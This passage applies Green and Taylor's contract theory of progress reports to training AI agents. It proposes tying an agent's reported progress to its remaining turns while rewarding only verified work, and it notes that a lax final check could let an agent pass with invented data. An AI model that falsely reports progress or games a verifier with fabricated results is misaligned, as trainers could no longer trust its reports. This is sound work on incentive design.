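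A false report of progress is unattractive because it starts the short final period with both breakthroughs still to come. If breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once in a period of that length, a truthful researcher has a 63% chance of finishing in time, compared with 26% for one who lied. Concealing real progress is also unattractive because it risks cancellation. The report itself earns no money. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* notes Green and Taylor's finding that all payments should come late.

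Green and Taylor also find that the sponsor gains by making progress reports slightly costly for the researcher to submit, and by making the first stage moderately harder than the second. The sponsor is worse off if the researcher can't observe progress either.

A trainer could apply the main idea by letting an agent's report change how many turns it has left, while rewarding only verified work. An agent that says it has the sales file might get ten more turns to finish. One that says it is still looking might instead face a 5% chance of being stopped after each turn, which gives it a 36% chance of lasting another 20 turns.

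The theory assumes that the sponsor can commit to ending projects at random, which fits training well because a training program can do this automatically. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, a sponsor who can't make this commitment gives the contractor more time instead. A trainer also has options that Green and Taylor's sponsor lacks. It can often check the first stage directly, and it can give negative rewards, whereas the researcher's limited liability restricts the sponsor's power to impose penalties.

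Other assumptions are harder to meet. One is that the researcher understands the contract and works out the best response, whereas a model learns only from the rollouts it happens to produce. Another is that the sponsor can verify completion. If the final check accepts a report based on invented data, B needs no breakthrough, and ten turns are enough.

The theory also assumes everyone knows from the start that the project is worth funding to completion, but in the sales task, the file may not exist. Under Green and Taylor's contract, an agent that correctly reports that it is missing would get the same treatment as one that has made no progress yet.
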